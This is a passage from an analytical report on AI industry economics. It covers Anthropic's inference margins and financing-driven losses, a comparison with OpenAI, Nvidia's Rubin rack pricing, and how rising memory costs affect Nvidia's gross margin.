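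Newer hardware added to the gain. In the same benchmark, Nvidia's GB300 system produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the H100, with both at their best settings, while each chip cost about 70% more to own and run. Each token therefore cost about a tenth as much as on the H100 (1.7 divided by 17). When the GB300 used a less precise number format that the H100 doesn't support, the cost per token was about a twentieth.

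If Anthropic's costs had fallen by 90% and its prices had stayed the same, a margin of 38% would have become 94%. The estimated margin rose much less. Providers replace their chips gradually, and Anthropic also runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips. The benchmark compares the best available setup with the best older one, and a provider that had already adopted some of the software improvements had less to gain.

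Some of the savings went to customers. In November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of earlier Opus models. Nishball and colleagues think Anthropic's margin on Opus tokens rose anyway, which would mean the cost of producing them fell by more than two-thirds.

Caching affects both the price of tokens and the cost of serving them. Opus 4.7 had a list price of $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens, and $25 per million output tokens. In SemiAnalysis's coding work, agents read about 300 tokens for every one they wrote, and over 90% of the input was cached. If exactly 90% is cached, 300 million input tokens cost $285 and one million output tokens cost $25, an average of $1.03 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis's own estimate is $0.99.

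A customer quoted $5 per million tokens therefore pays about $1 per million on average. This reduces the provider's revenue per token, and its margin rises only if caching cuts its costs by a larger proportion. If fresh input sells for $5 per million tokens and costs $2 to process, the margin is 60%. Cached input at $0.50 has a higher margin only if it costs less than $0.20 to serve. This is plausible because the provider skips most of the processing, though it still has to store the earlier results and load them into memory.

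Customers have also moved to more expensive models. Nishball and colleagues report that most of Anthropic's volume shifted from the mid-priced Sonnet to Opus, and that a faster version of Opus sold for six times the standard price. Anthropic has since added a model priced above Opus. Sacra lists input prices per million tokens of $2 for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, with output at five times those prices. A shift to a more expensive model raises the margin if the price increases by a larger percentage than the cost.

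It's unclear how much of the margin increase this explains. SemiAnalysis reports that the average price per token fell sharply, mainly because of caching, but also claims that Anthropic's average price rose because of the shift to Opus. Both can be true only if the claimed rise excludes the effect of caching. Lower production costs are the better-supported explanation, and SemiAnalysis attributes most of the margin increase to them.

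### Why the net loss reached $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, about three times its revenue, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Another $8.5 billion or so also came from outside operations.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 when its shares are worth $10, and receives the right to take ten shares instead of repayment. If the share price rises to $30, the note is worth $300. A company that values its notes at market prices must then show a debt of $300 and book the extra $200 as a loss. This loss grows as the share price rises, even though the company has paid nothing.

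Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the first-half net loss to such revaluations. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 2025, when an accounting charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion net loss.

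The revaluations are a cost to the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of a more valuable company. But none of this money went to a chip maker or a cloud company, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of revenue and compute costs. The revaluations stop once the lenders' notes convert into shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) already treats the notes as effectively converted and calls the company profitable based on its cash flow. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

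### A comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The closest Anthropic figure is its adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, because its $567 million loss includes costs that adjusted figures usually leave out. Each company chooses its own adjustments, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap of more than $13 billion.

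Anthropic's revenue is harder to compare with OpenAI's because the two companies count it differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue was calculated this way, while OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion.

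Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20 as commission, and the compute costs $50. A provider that counts the full $100 as revenue has a revenue-to-compute ratio of 2.0, while one that counts only the $80 it receives has a ratio of 1.6. Both make $30 before other costs. Dollar profits are therefore comparable between Anthropic and OpenAI, but margins and revenue-to-compute ratios are only roughly comparable.

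OpenAI's ratio of revenue to compute spending can be roughly estimated. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion gives a ratio of 0.8. If that revenue excludes partners' shares, including them as Anthropic does might raise it by 40%, to $14 billion, and the ratio to 1.1. Both ratios are well below Anthropic's 1.72 and closer to Anthropic's ratio between late 2025 and early 2026.

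OpenAI's ratio doesn't seem to have changed much since 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion for that year, based on OpenAI's audited statement, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Epoch AI's figures imply about $17 billion of compute spending in 2025, which gives a ratio of just under 0.8.

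Part of the difference between the companies comes from their customers. Sacra reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Because ChatGPT has a free version, OpenAI pays for a lot of inference that brings in little or no revenue. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay by use, and about 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provide 74% of its revenue. OpenAI may also be spending more on research relative to its revenue, but its quarterly revenue and adjusted loss don't show how it divides its compute. Comparing the two companies' net losses doesn't resolve this either, since both depend heavily on changes in the value of their financing.

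### Whether research spending is optional

If serving customers is so profitable, Anthropic's losses might simply reflect its investment in research. Without the $6.0 billion it spent on research compute, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $5.3 billion, or 32% of revenue, in the first half of 2026. Past research also paid off quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. Over the next six months, models based partly on that research brought in $13.3 billion more than the cost of the compute needed to serve them. A factory owner earning that kind of return would be expected to build more factories, and accountants would spread the cost over several years instead of charging it all to the first.

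But models lose their value much faster than factories do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70% a year. Suppose Anthropic stopped all research and kept the same volume of work. A year later, it would earn $30 for every $100 it earns now. Even if serving costs also fell by 70%, from $18 to about $5, it would have about $25 left to cover the $49 it now spends on staff, sales and everything else. It could save some of that $49 by dismissing its researchers, but it would need to cut the $49 by about half to break even.

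The volume probably wouldn't stay the same, either. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them whenever a new release changes which model is best. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to its models becoming less impressive relative to its rivals'. Other things changed too, including OpenAI's price cuts, so the slowdown is only suggestive evidence that falling behind reduces sales. But Anthropic was still spending heavily on research at the time, and a provider that had stopped would presumably have done worse.

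Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over much of the work of improving AI. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence by itself. But even the optimistic case for providers' margins depends on continued research. Nishball and colleagues argue that competition won't erode these margins because compute is too scarce for any one laboratory to serve the whole market and cheaper open-weight models are noticeably worse at real work. Both arguments apply to laboratories with models at the frontier.

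Some research spending is therefore closer to maintenance than to investment, although the accounts don't show how much. A provider could skip research for a quarter and report an excellent profit, but it could hardly do so for a year, so the 82% inference margin overstates what Anthropic can keep. The operating loss understates it to the extent that this year's research will produce growth and not just replace ageing models.

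Chip owners receive the same rent for a chip whether Anthropic uses it for research or to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid them about twice as much for research as for serving customers. The research income is less secure, because Anthropic doesn't need the research to fill customer orders and could cut it quickly wherever its contracts allow.

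## The price of Nvidia's Rubin systems: what buyers would pay and what Nvidia charges

The rent a model provider pays for a chip depends partly on what Nvidia charged the cloud company for it. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues argued that Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC were charging far less than buyers would pay. In their account, suppliers of chips, power and memory captured all the value from AI between 2023 and 2025. When agents began to work well in December 2025, demand for tokens soared, but Nvidia and TSMC barely changed their prices, so the gains went to model providers.

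Their main example is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that was due later in 2026. It replaces the GB300 rack from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. They estimated that a Rubin system costs $38.1 per watt to buy and install, against $37.4 for the GB300, although Rubin does more than twice as much computation per watt. Each Rubin chip draws 2,300 watts, up from 1,400. If the rest of the system's power use grows in proportion, the cost per chip rises by about two-thirds. Computation per chip more than triples. Nvidia raised its price per chip, but by much less than performance improved.

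SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, and a claim that Nvidia could charge much more is the kind investors pay for. Its figures for server costs and long-term rents are estimates. Buyers and sellers negotiate most of these prices privately, so outsiders can check only some of them.

### The floor: what a cloud company needs to earn

A cloud company will buy a Rubin system only if renting it out earns a good enough return. Nishball and colleagues estimated that a typical GB300 project earns 15.6% a year on a five-year contract, with 15% of the rent paid in advance. For Rubin to earn the same return, each chip has to rent for at least $4.92 an hour.

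The return here is the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which all the later income is worth exactly the upfront cost today. Let K be the upfront cost per chip, R a year's rent, M a year's running costs and i the return. The advance payment is 15% of five years' rent, or 0.75R, and the renter pays 0.85R in each of the five years. Then

K = 0.75R + (0.85R − M) × [1 − (1 + i)⁻⁵] / i.

At $4.92 an hour, a chip in constant use brings in about $43,100 a year (R). If it costs $1 an hour to run and has no resale value after five years, a 15.6% return implies an upfront cost of about $124,000 per chip, including its share of the rack, network and installation.

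On these assumptions, every $31,000 added to the upfront cost raises the floor by about $1 an hour. Higher electricity prices also raise it. If investors demanded a return of 20% a year instead of 15.6%, the floor would rise only to about $5.22.

### The ceiling: what a renter would pay

A petaFLOP is a quadrillion floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Chip makers use the term for a speed of a quadrillion operations per second. At a rent of $0.70 per petaFLOP-hour, $0.70 buys one hour on hardware of that speed, or at most 3.6 quintillion operations.

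Nishball and colleagues put the five-year rent for a GB300 at about $0.70 per petaFLOP-hour. A customer training a model has no reason to pay more for the same computation on a newer chip. Their ceiling for Rubin is $12.25 an hour, which implies a speed of 17.5 petaFLOPs per chip ($12.25 ÷ $0.70).

Customers also expect computation to get cheaper with each generation. A more cautious price of $0.55 per petaFLOP-hour, slightly below the past trend, gives a rent of $9.63 an hour, still nearly twice the floor. At the floor, a petaFLOP-hour costs $0.28, 60% less than on a GB300.

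The ceiling depends on the rent for older chips, so a shortage raises it. Rubin deliveries should lower it, because the owners of GB300s will have to cut their rents to compete once enough Rubin racks are running. So $12.25 is a reasonable estimate of what the first renters might pay, but it is probably too high for later ones.

It also relies on advertised speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, and real jobs reach only part of these. For inference, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and Rubin's advantage there may be larger. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin engineering samples running DeepSeek R1 delivered five times as much performance per dollar as the GB200, the version before the GB300. Nvidia claims a larger gain, putting Rubin's cost per million tokens at about a tenth of the GB200's (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack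 strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*).

If the fivefold advantage held generally, a renter could pay around $25 an hour for Rubin before the GB200 produced tokens more cheaply. But the GB200 is a weaker baseline than the GB300, and a single older model isn't a typical workload. The result makes it plausible that renters could justify paying more than $12.25 an hour for inference, but it doesn't establish the maximum.

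### Dividing the gap

The gap between the floor and the ceiling is $7.33. Nvidia can take some of it by charging more for its systems, which raises the floor. Cloud companies can take some by charging rents above the floor. The renter keeps the rest as cheaper computation.

Nishball and colleagues thought Nvidia could raise server prices by about 40%. That would raise the floor to roughly $6 on the assumptions above. They estimated that cloud companies could then charge $8.00 and earn 38% a year, while renters would still pay about a third less per petaFLOP-hour than on a GB300.

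| | Rent per chip-hour | Extra for Nvidia | Extra for the cloud company | Renter's saving against GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prices and rents as estimated in May | $4.92 | $0 | $0 | $7.33 |
| Cloud companies raise rents, Nvidia does not | $9.63 | $0 | $4.71 | $2.62 |
| Nvidia raises server prices by 40%, rents rise to $8 | $8.00 | $1.08 | $2.00 | $4.25 |
| Nvidia takes the whole gap | $12.25 | $7.33 | $0 | $0 |

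In the last row, each chip would cost about $353,000 up front, almost three times as much as in the first.

Data-centre contracts suggest that the length of the commitment largely determines who captures the gap between what buyers would pay and what Nvidia charges. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, and five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Construction and equipment cost $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years. A renter who commits for five years therefore pays close to that cost, but takes on the risk of not needing the chips before the contract ends.

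### Why Nvidia and TSMC might hold back

Nishball and colleagues offer several explanations for Nvidia's restraint, all of them conjectures from outside the company.

One possible reason for Nvidia's restraint is antitrust. Regulators are already looking at its dominance in chips, networking and software, and a steep price increase during a shortage would attract more attention. This would explain caution about chip prices, but it fits less well with how Nvidia prices its networking equipment. SemiAnalysis surveyed cloud companies and found that the smaller ones could pay twice as much as the largest for the same Nvidia network switch. A 94% higher networking bill adds only about 10% to the cost of a whole cluster, but a company mainly worried about regulators would probably avoid charging customers such different prices for the same product.

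Another explanation for Nvidia's restraint on prices is that it wants to keep its customers from moving to rival chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are all developing their own, and each increase in Nvidia's prices makes those projects more worthwhile. Nvidia could raise its prices this year and lose few sales, because rival chips need the same scarce TSMC wafers and memory. But a new chip takes years to design, and Nvidia may be more concerned about its sales in 2029. If the big customers keep expanding their own chip projects just as fast while Nvidia's prices stay low, the restraint isn't working.

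Nvidia may also be charging less than it could in order to build long-term relationships with customers. Nishball and colleagues compare it to a central bank that supports the whole AI industry so that demand keeps growing. TSMC has done this for years, giving up some profit in booms in the expectation of steadier business in downturns. The strategy can be judged only when demand falls. If customers then cancel orders and demand discounts as readily as they would with a supplier that had charged them the maximum, Nvidia will have gained nothing by charging less.

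Or Nvidia may have misjudged the market, as Nishball and colleagues also suggest. That explanation is less plausible now than it was in May. Cape Fear Advisors quote an October talk in which Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and used a figure of $40 billion for its yearly revenue. That revenue figure matches only the short-term contracts, so Huang was, if anything, overestimating what the chips earn.

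Part of the gap between $4.92 and $12.25 may be money that Nvidia could collect only by selling fewer systems, an explanation to which SemiAnalysis gives little weight. Nvidia sells enormous quantities, and its revenue grew by 20% in a single quarter. To sell that many systems, it needs buyers whose customers will sign for five years, and those customers pay far less than the highest bidder would for a few months' use.

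The need to find more buyers is a less convincing explanation for TSMC's restraint on prices. Nishball and colleagues expected demand for its N3 process, which is used to make the current generation of AI chips, to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and the designers of Amazon's and Google's chips were all competing for N3 wafers, yet the price stayed fairly stable. Nishball and colleagues call this a strategic error, though they think TSMC is more likely to ask for prepayments and guaranteed orders than to raise prices sharply.

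They call N3 capacity arguably the tightest constraint on AI chips, whereas Epoch AI considers advanced wafers a milder constraint than memory. The two may disagree because Epoch AI's wafer figures cover 2024 and 2025, before all the major AI chips had moved to N3.

If TSMC did charge more, who would pay depends on how Nvidia sets its prices. If Nvidia prices its systems to keep a 75% gross margin, an extra $1,000 in wafer costs raises the system price by $4,000, and cloud companies and renters pay all of it. If Nvidia already charges as much as it is willing to, the $1,000 comes out of its own profit. Huang said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more. Nishball and colleagues infer from this that Nvidia would welcome higher wafer prices, because its rivals could afford them less easily.

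### Rents and system prices since May

Chip rents have gone up. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that the supply of chips for rent had "gone to zero". By early December, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to the index company Ornn. SemiAnalysis's index rose from $5.52 to $6.62 over the same period. Both indexes' figures come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the rental market.

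The indexes show the same direction but different prices. A third reading, in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November and the newer B300, the chip in the GB300 rack, at $10.85. SemiAnalysis's May estimates imply that a GB300 chip cost less than about $3.75 an hour on a five-year contract. Most of the difference between $3.75 and $10.85 probably comes from the length of the contract, so it doesn't mean that the price has tripled since May.

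At rents like these, a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. A Rubin system takes more than three years to pay for itself under the assumptions used for the floor. Cloud companies that had chips available to rent out in autumn 2026 were therefore collecting a large scarcity rent, while those that had signed five-year contracts earlier were not.

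In November the shortage showed signs of easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers describe startups that had rented more servers than they needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips.

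SpaceX's cut from $15.50 to $11 looks less dramatic beside the indexes, because the old price was far above the going rate for a B300 and the new one is close to it. Сизов also quotes Ornn's head of markets, who saw a small, one-time dip after new American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. One cloud executive estimated that the limits might return a gigawatt of capacity to the market, but he did not think this would cause a glut. Rents in early December were still well above September's, but a few weeks of data can't rule out a longer decline.

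System prices have moved later and by less. In August, the companies that assemble Nvidia servers told large customers that many prices for systems shipped from early 2027 would rise by more than 15%, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). The increase covers Rubin and Blackwell systems, and Fortune attributes it to the rising cost of memory. On the earlier assumptions, a 15% increase in the whole upfront cost would raise the rental floor by $0.60, to about $5.50. That is much less than the 40% increase SemiAnalysis thought possible, and much of the extra money will go to memory makers.

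Nvidia's results don't yet show what it earns on Rubin. The racks began shipping in the quarter to October 25, but Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that the company disclosed neither the number shipped nor an average price. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, almost the same as the 75.0% a quarter earlier, so it shows no sign that the company had begun to keep a larger share of each sale.

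### Did model providers capture "all the value"?

Nishball and colleagues wrote in May that AI laboratories were capturing "all the value". In dollars of profit, this was never close to true.

| Most recent quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating income ($ billion) | Operating income per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to October 25, 2026 | 115.8 | 77.5 | $67 |
| Anthropic, to September 30, 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −$3 |

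Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. No company that mainly sells AI models earns anything comparable. Nvidia makes as much in about 27 hours as Anthropic did in operating profit in its best quarter. Not all of Nvidia's profit comes from the leading laboratories, but the total is large enough to rule out the idea that hardware profits had moved to those laboratories.

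The claim is partly right when measured by margin. By May, Anthropic's estimated inference margin had roughly reached Nvidia's gross margin of 75%. After research, staff and sales costs, Nvidia still keeps $67 of every $100 in revenue, while Anthropic loses $3.

The claim is most accurate when applied to new value, and even then only for a few months. The SemiAnalysis article appeared in the second quarter, when compute suppliers received only 32 cents of each extra dollar that Anthropic took in. By the third quarter, they received 80 cents.

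Even in the spring, customers were gaining too. Nishball and colleagues describe tasks that used to take thousands of dollars of staff time and now take a few dollars' worth of tokens. If that is typical, customers keep nearly all the value, and the AI labs could have captured, at most, the majority of the small share that goes to suppliers. The same article also lists cloud companies and memory makers among the companies that benefit.

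*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) uses two price indexes to show that token prices fell over 2026 while chip rents rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that providing AI costs more than customers pay for it. The indexes can't show that, because a chip produces many more tokens per hour than it used to, so a provider can pay more for the hour and still spend less on each token. But a provider that pays higher rents and charges lower prices keeps less of the gain from more efficient chips, and the rest goes to chip owners and the provider's customers.

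## Memory makers and the fall in Nvidia's margin

Hardware vendors also compete with one another for the money that cloud companies spend. Nvidia buys the memory in its systems from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, and memory prices rose so steeply in 2026 that Nvidia told investors to expect a lower gross margin.

### What high-bandwidth memory does

An AI chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait. Its makers stack memory chips and run thousands of tiny vertical wires through the stack, which sits beside the processor. A standard memory module in a personal computer transfers 64 bits at a time, while a recent HBM stack transfers 1,024 or 2,048.

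This memory has to hold the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training produced, and a record of the text in every session the chip is serving. For each token, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The bytes needed per token are

2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number.

A model with 80 layers, 1,024 numbers per list and one byte per number needs about 164 kilobytes of memory per token. A 1,000-token chat takes up 0.16 gigabytes, and a 100,000-token agent session takes up 16 gigabytes. A group of chips with 100 gigabytes free after loading the parameters can serve about 600 of these chats at once, or six of the agent sessions.

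Long sessions also use more memory bandwidth. To produce each user's next token, the chips read the parameters once for the whole batch, then read each user's keys and values separately. In the example, one read of the parameters serves 600 chats but only six agents. Providers can compress the keys and values or move idle sessions to cheaper memory, so real figures vary a lot between models, but longer agent jobs still need more memory per customer.

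### Why only three companies make it

HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Making DRAM at a competitive cost takes enormous factories and long experience, and repeated price crashes drove most producers out. Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012. Stacking the chips is also difficult, because one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. Chip designers test a supplier's HBM at length before buying. CXMT of China makes ordinary DRAM, but American export controls limit the equipment it can buy.

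A new memory factory takes two or three years to build and equip, and it needs more time after that before enough of its chips work. All three makers lost money on memory in the glut of 2023, so they have good reason to want firm orders before they build. Converting existing production from ordinary memory to HBM is faster, but it leaves less memory for other buyers. *Nvidia's (NASDAQ: NVDA) $390 Billion Memory Stockpile* (Scott, 2026) explains that Apple and other device makers compete for the same wafer capacity.

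Scott reports that Apple's gross margin fell to 47.9% in the September quarter from 50.1% three months earlier, and that Apple forecast 45–46% for December. Apple's finance chief said that memory costs accounted for more than the whole fall, after adjusting for tariff refunds. HP passed more of the cost on to customers, and its PC revenue rose even though it sold 16% fewer PCs.

Nvidia can afford to outbid these companies. Suppose it sells a system for $100,000 that costs $25,000 to make, including $10,000 of memory. If it can't build one more system because it lacks the memory, it loses $75,000 of gross profit. It would gain by paying any price below $85,000 for the memory in that system. In August 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that without supply limits the company's growth would be "a lot higher" than the 70% it was forecasting, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making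 a whole lot more money*.

According to Scott, analysts expect Micron's revenue to more than double to $276 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, after roughly tripling in 2026. Revenue would then have grown more than sixfold in two years, far faster than factories can expand output, so most of the increase must come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive products.

Price increases raise a memory maker's profit by a larger percentage than its revenue. A part that costs $5 to make and sells for $10 has a gross margin of 50%. If the price rises to $20 and the cost stays at $5, the margin rises to 75%, about the same as Nvidia's.

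### Nvidia's margin forecast and supply commitments

In November 2025, on NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said that input costs were rising but the company was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies. Nine months later, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year".

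| Period | Nvidia's gross margin |
|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2025 | 72.4% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027 (August forecast) | 71–72% |
| Fiscal year to January 2028 (August forecast) | 72–73% |

Kress expected the margin to recover slightly after January because price increases Nvidia had already negotiated would take effect. The margin for the October quarter was higher than Nvidia's forecast of 74%, which S&P Global (2026) noted was below analysts' expectations.

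Nvidia's gross profit would still rise under its forecast, because higher sales would outweigh the lower margin. Blackwood reported that Nvidia forecast revenue of nearly $130 billion for the January quarter. At a 71.5% margin, its gross profit would be about $93 billion, up about $6 billion from $86.6 billion in the October quarter. At a 75% margin, it would be $97.5 billion, so the lower margin would cost Nvidia about $4.5 billion.

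Nvidia's supply commitments (its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity) have grown much faster than its sales. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in August and a reported $390 billion in November. The August total came mainly from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026). Scott also attributes most of the later $111 billion increase to multi-year memory deals.

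Nvidia is also reserving other parts. In November, it announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the small boards that connect chips to the rest of a system. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

About $203 billion of the $390 billion falls in the fiscal year to January 2028. Nvidia's revenue for the current fiscal year should come to about $424 billion, and in November it raised its growth forecast for the following year to roughly 75%, which implies revenue of about $741 billion. At a gross margin of 72.5%, the cost of sales would be $204 billion, almost exactly the $203 billion committed. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of the parts will go into systems that Nvidia sells later. Still, Nvidia seems to have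 arranged most of next year's supply already.

### If the cost of memory doubles

In the earlier example of the $100,000 system, the memory cost rises from $10,000 to $20,000. Other costs stay at $15,000, and the number of systems sold doesn't change.

| | Price | Total cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | 75% |
| Price stays fixed | $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | 65% |
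| Nvidia passes on the cost | $110,000 | $35,000 | $75,000 | 68% |
| Nvidia keeps the same percentage markup | $140,000 | $35,000 | $105,000 | 75% |

The memory maker receives an extra $10,000 in all three cases. If the price stays fixed, Nvidia pays the whole amount. If Nvidia raises the price by $10,000, the cloud company pays, and Nvidia earns the same amount in dollars, but its margin falls by seven points. To restore its 75% margin, Nvidia has to raise the price by $40,000, of which $10,000 goes to the memory maker and $30,000 to Nvidia.

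The cloud company can recover the increase only on new rental contracts, not on capacity it has already promised at a fixed rent.

Nvidia's forecasts imply that it will raise prices by more than its costs rise, but not by enough to keep its full markup. If the reported 15% price rise for 2027 takes the $100,000 system to $115,000, and the margin settles at 72.5%, the system's cost must have risen to about $31,600. The buyer then pays $15,000 more, of which about $6,600 covers higher costs and about $8,400 is extra gross profit for Nvidia.

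The 15% may not apply to everything Nvidia sells, and a Rubin system isn't the same product as a Blackwell one. But at a margin of 72.5%, an average price increase of 3.5% would be enough to keep Nvidia's gross profit per system at $75,000. So a fall from 75% to 72.5% may mean that Nvidia is adding a smaller percentage markup to higher costs, and doesn't by itself mean that memory makers are taking money from Nvidia.

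Nvidia can probably raise its prices without losing many sales, because customers already want more systems than it can build, whereas HP's customers could put off buying a new PC. And if SemiAnalysis was right that Nvidia had been charging far less for Rubin than buyers would pay, the company already had room to raise prices before memory became more expensive.

### Why the timing of contracts matters

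If Nvidia agrees in June to deliver the system in December for $100,000, and memory prices double in September, its margin depends on when it fixed the price of the memory. If it did so in June, its margin stays at 75% and the memory maker misses out on $10,000. If it waited until November to buy the memory, it pays the extra $10,000 itself and can recover it only on later orders.

The expected low point in Nvidia's margin in the January quarter fits this second case. Kress said in August that some large customers had placed orders for shipment over several quarters. Nvidia presumably agreed on the prices of many of these orders before it knew how expensive memory would become.

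Zafar reports in *NVIDIA CFO Teases Rivals Caught Off Guard by Memory Shortage* that Kress has also said Nvidia ordered memory early because it saw the price surge coming. That appears to conflict with the admission in August that prices had risen more than expected. The statements could both be true if the early orders covered only part of what Nvidia needed, or if they guaranteed the quantity but let the price move with the market, which would leave Nvidia's margin unprotected.

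Fixed prices carry the opposite risk. Suppose Nvidia commits to pay $20,000 for each system's memory through 2029, and the market price falls to $10,000 in 2028. A rival that buys at market prices could then undercut Nvidia by $10,000 a system without earning less. The memory makers would keep collecting 2026 prices after the shortage ended. Nvidia has committed $390 billion, so it could lose a lot this way, though its contracts may include price adjustments.

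### A short delay or a lasting change

Nvidia's margin may be falling only because its costs rose a few months before it could raise prices. The margin has recovered from a lower level before. Nvidia reported a margin of 60.5% in early 2025, after taking a charge for chips that new American export rules kept it from selling to China. Without the charge, its adjusted margin would have been 71.3%, and a year later it was 75.0%. That recovery is weak evidence about 2027, because memory didn't cause the earlier dip.

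October's 74.8% margin is better evidence. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin had already brought in $20 billion by then, so the start of Rubin sales hadn't hurt the margin much. Kress also said in August that Nvidia would keep aiming for a margin in the mid-seventies, according to Financial News' *NVIDIA Faces Memory Crunch as Margins Fall* (2026).

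But Nvidia's own forecast doesn't fit a short delay. If the cost of a $100,000 system rose once, to $28,500, a 15% price increase would bring the margin back to about 75%, but Nvidia forecast only 72–73% for the whole fiscal year. Either it expects memory to keep getting more expensive, as Kress indicated, or the 15% increase will apply to only part of its sales. The margin may turn out higher, because the forecast dates from August and Shilov reports that by November, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year.

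Nvidia's margin will most likely recover partly, with the company keeping a smaller percentage of each sale but earning more dollars per system. Kress argued that the demand driving Nvidia's growth also caused the memory shortage. That is true, but that demand also lets memory makers charge Nvidia more.

The quarter from February to April 2027 should be the first to show the effect of the price increases. If Nvidia's margin returns to about 75% during 2027 while memory stays expensive, the fall came from a delay in passing higher costs on to customers. If the margin stays at 72% or lower after the increases have reached most orders, Nvidia has lost some of its ability to mark up its costs. A recovery caused by falling memory prices would be little evidence of pricing power, because even a company that couldn't raise its prices would benefit from cheaper parts.

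Nvidia's total gross profit could rise even if it earns less on each system, because it plans to sell far more of them. Gross profit per system would be a more useful measure, though outsiders would have to estimate it from shipments and adjust for the switch to Rubin. The memory makers' margins for the same months would also help. If their margins and Nvidia's both rise, cloud companies and their customers are paying for both increases.

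## Model providers' chip contracts and the suppliers who finance them

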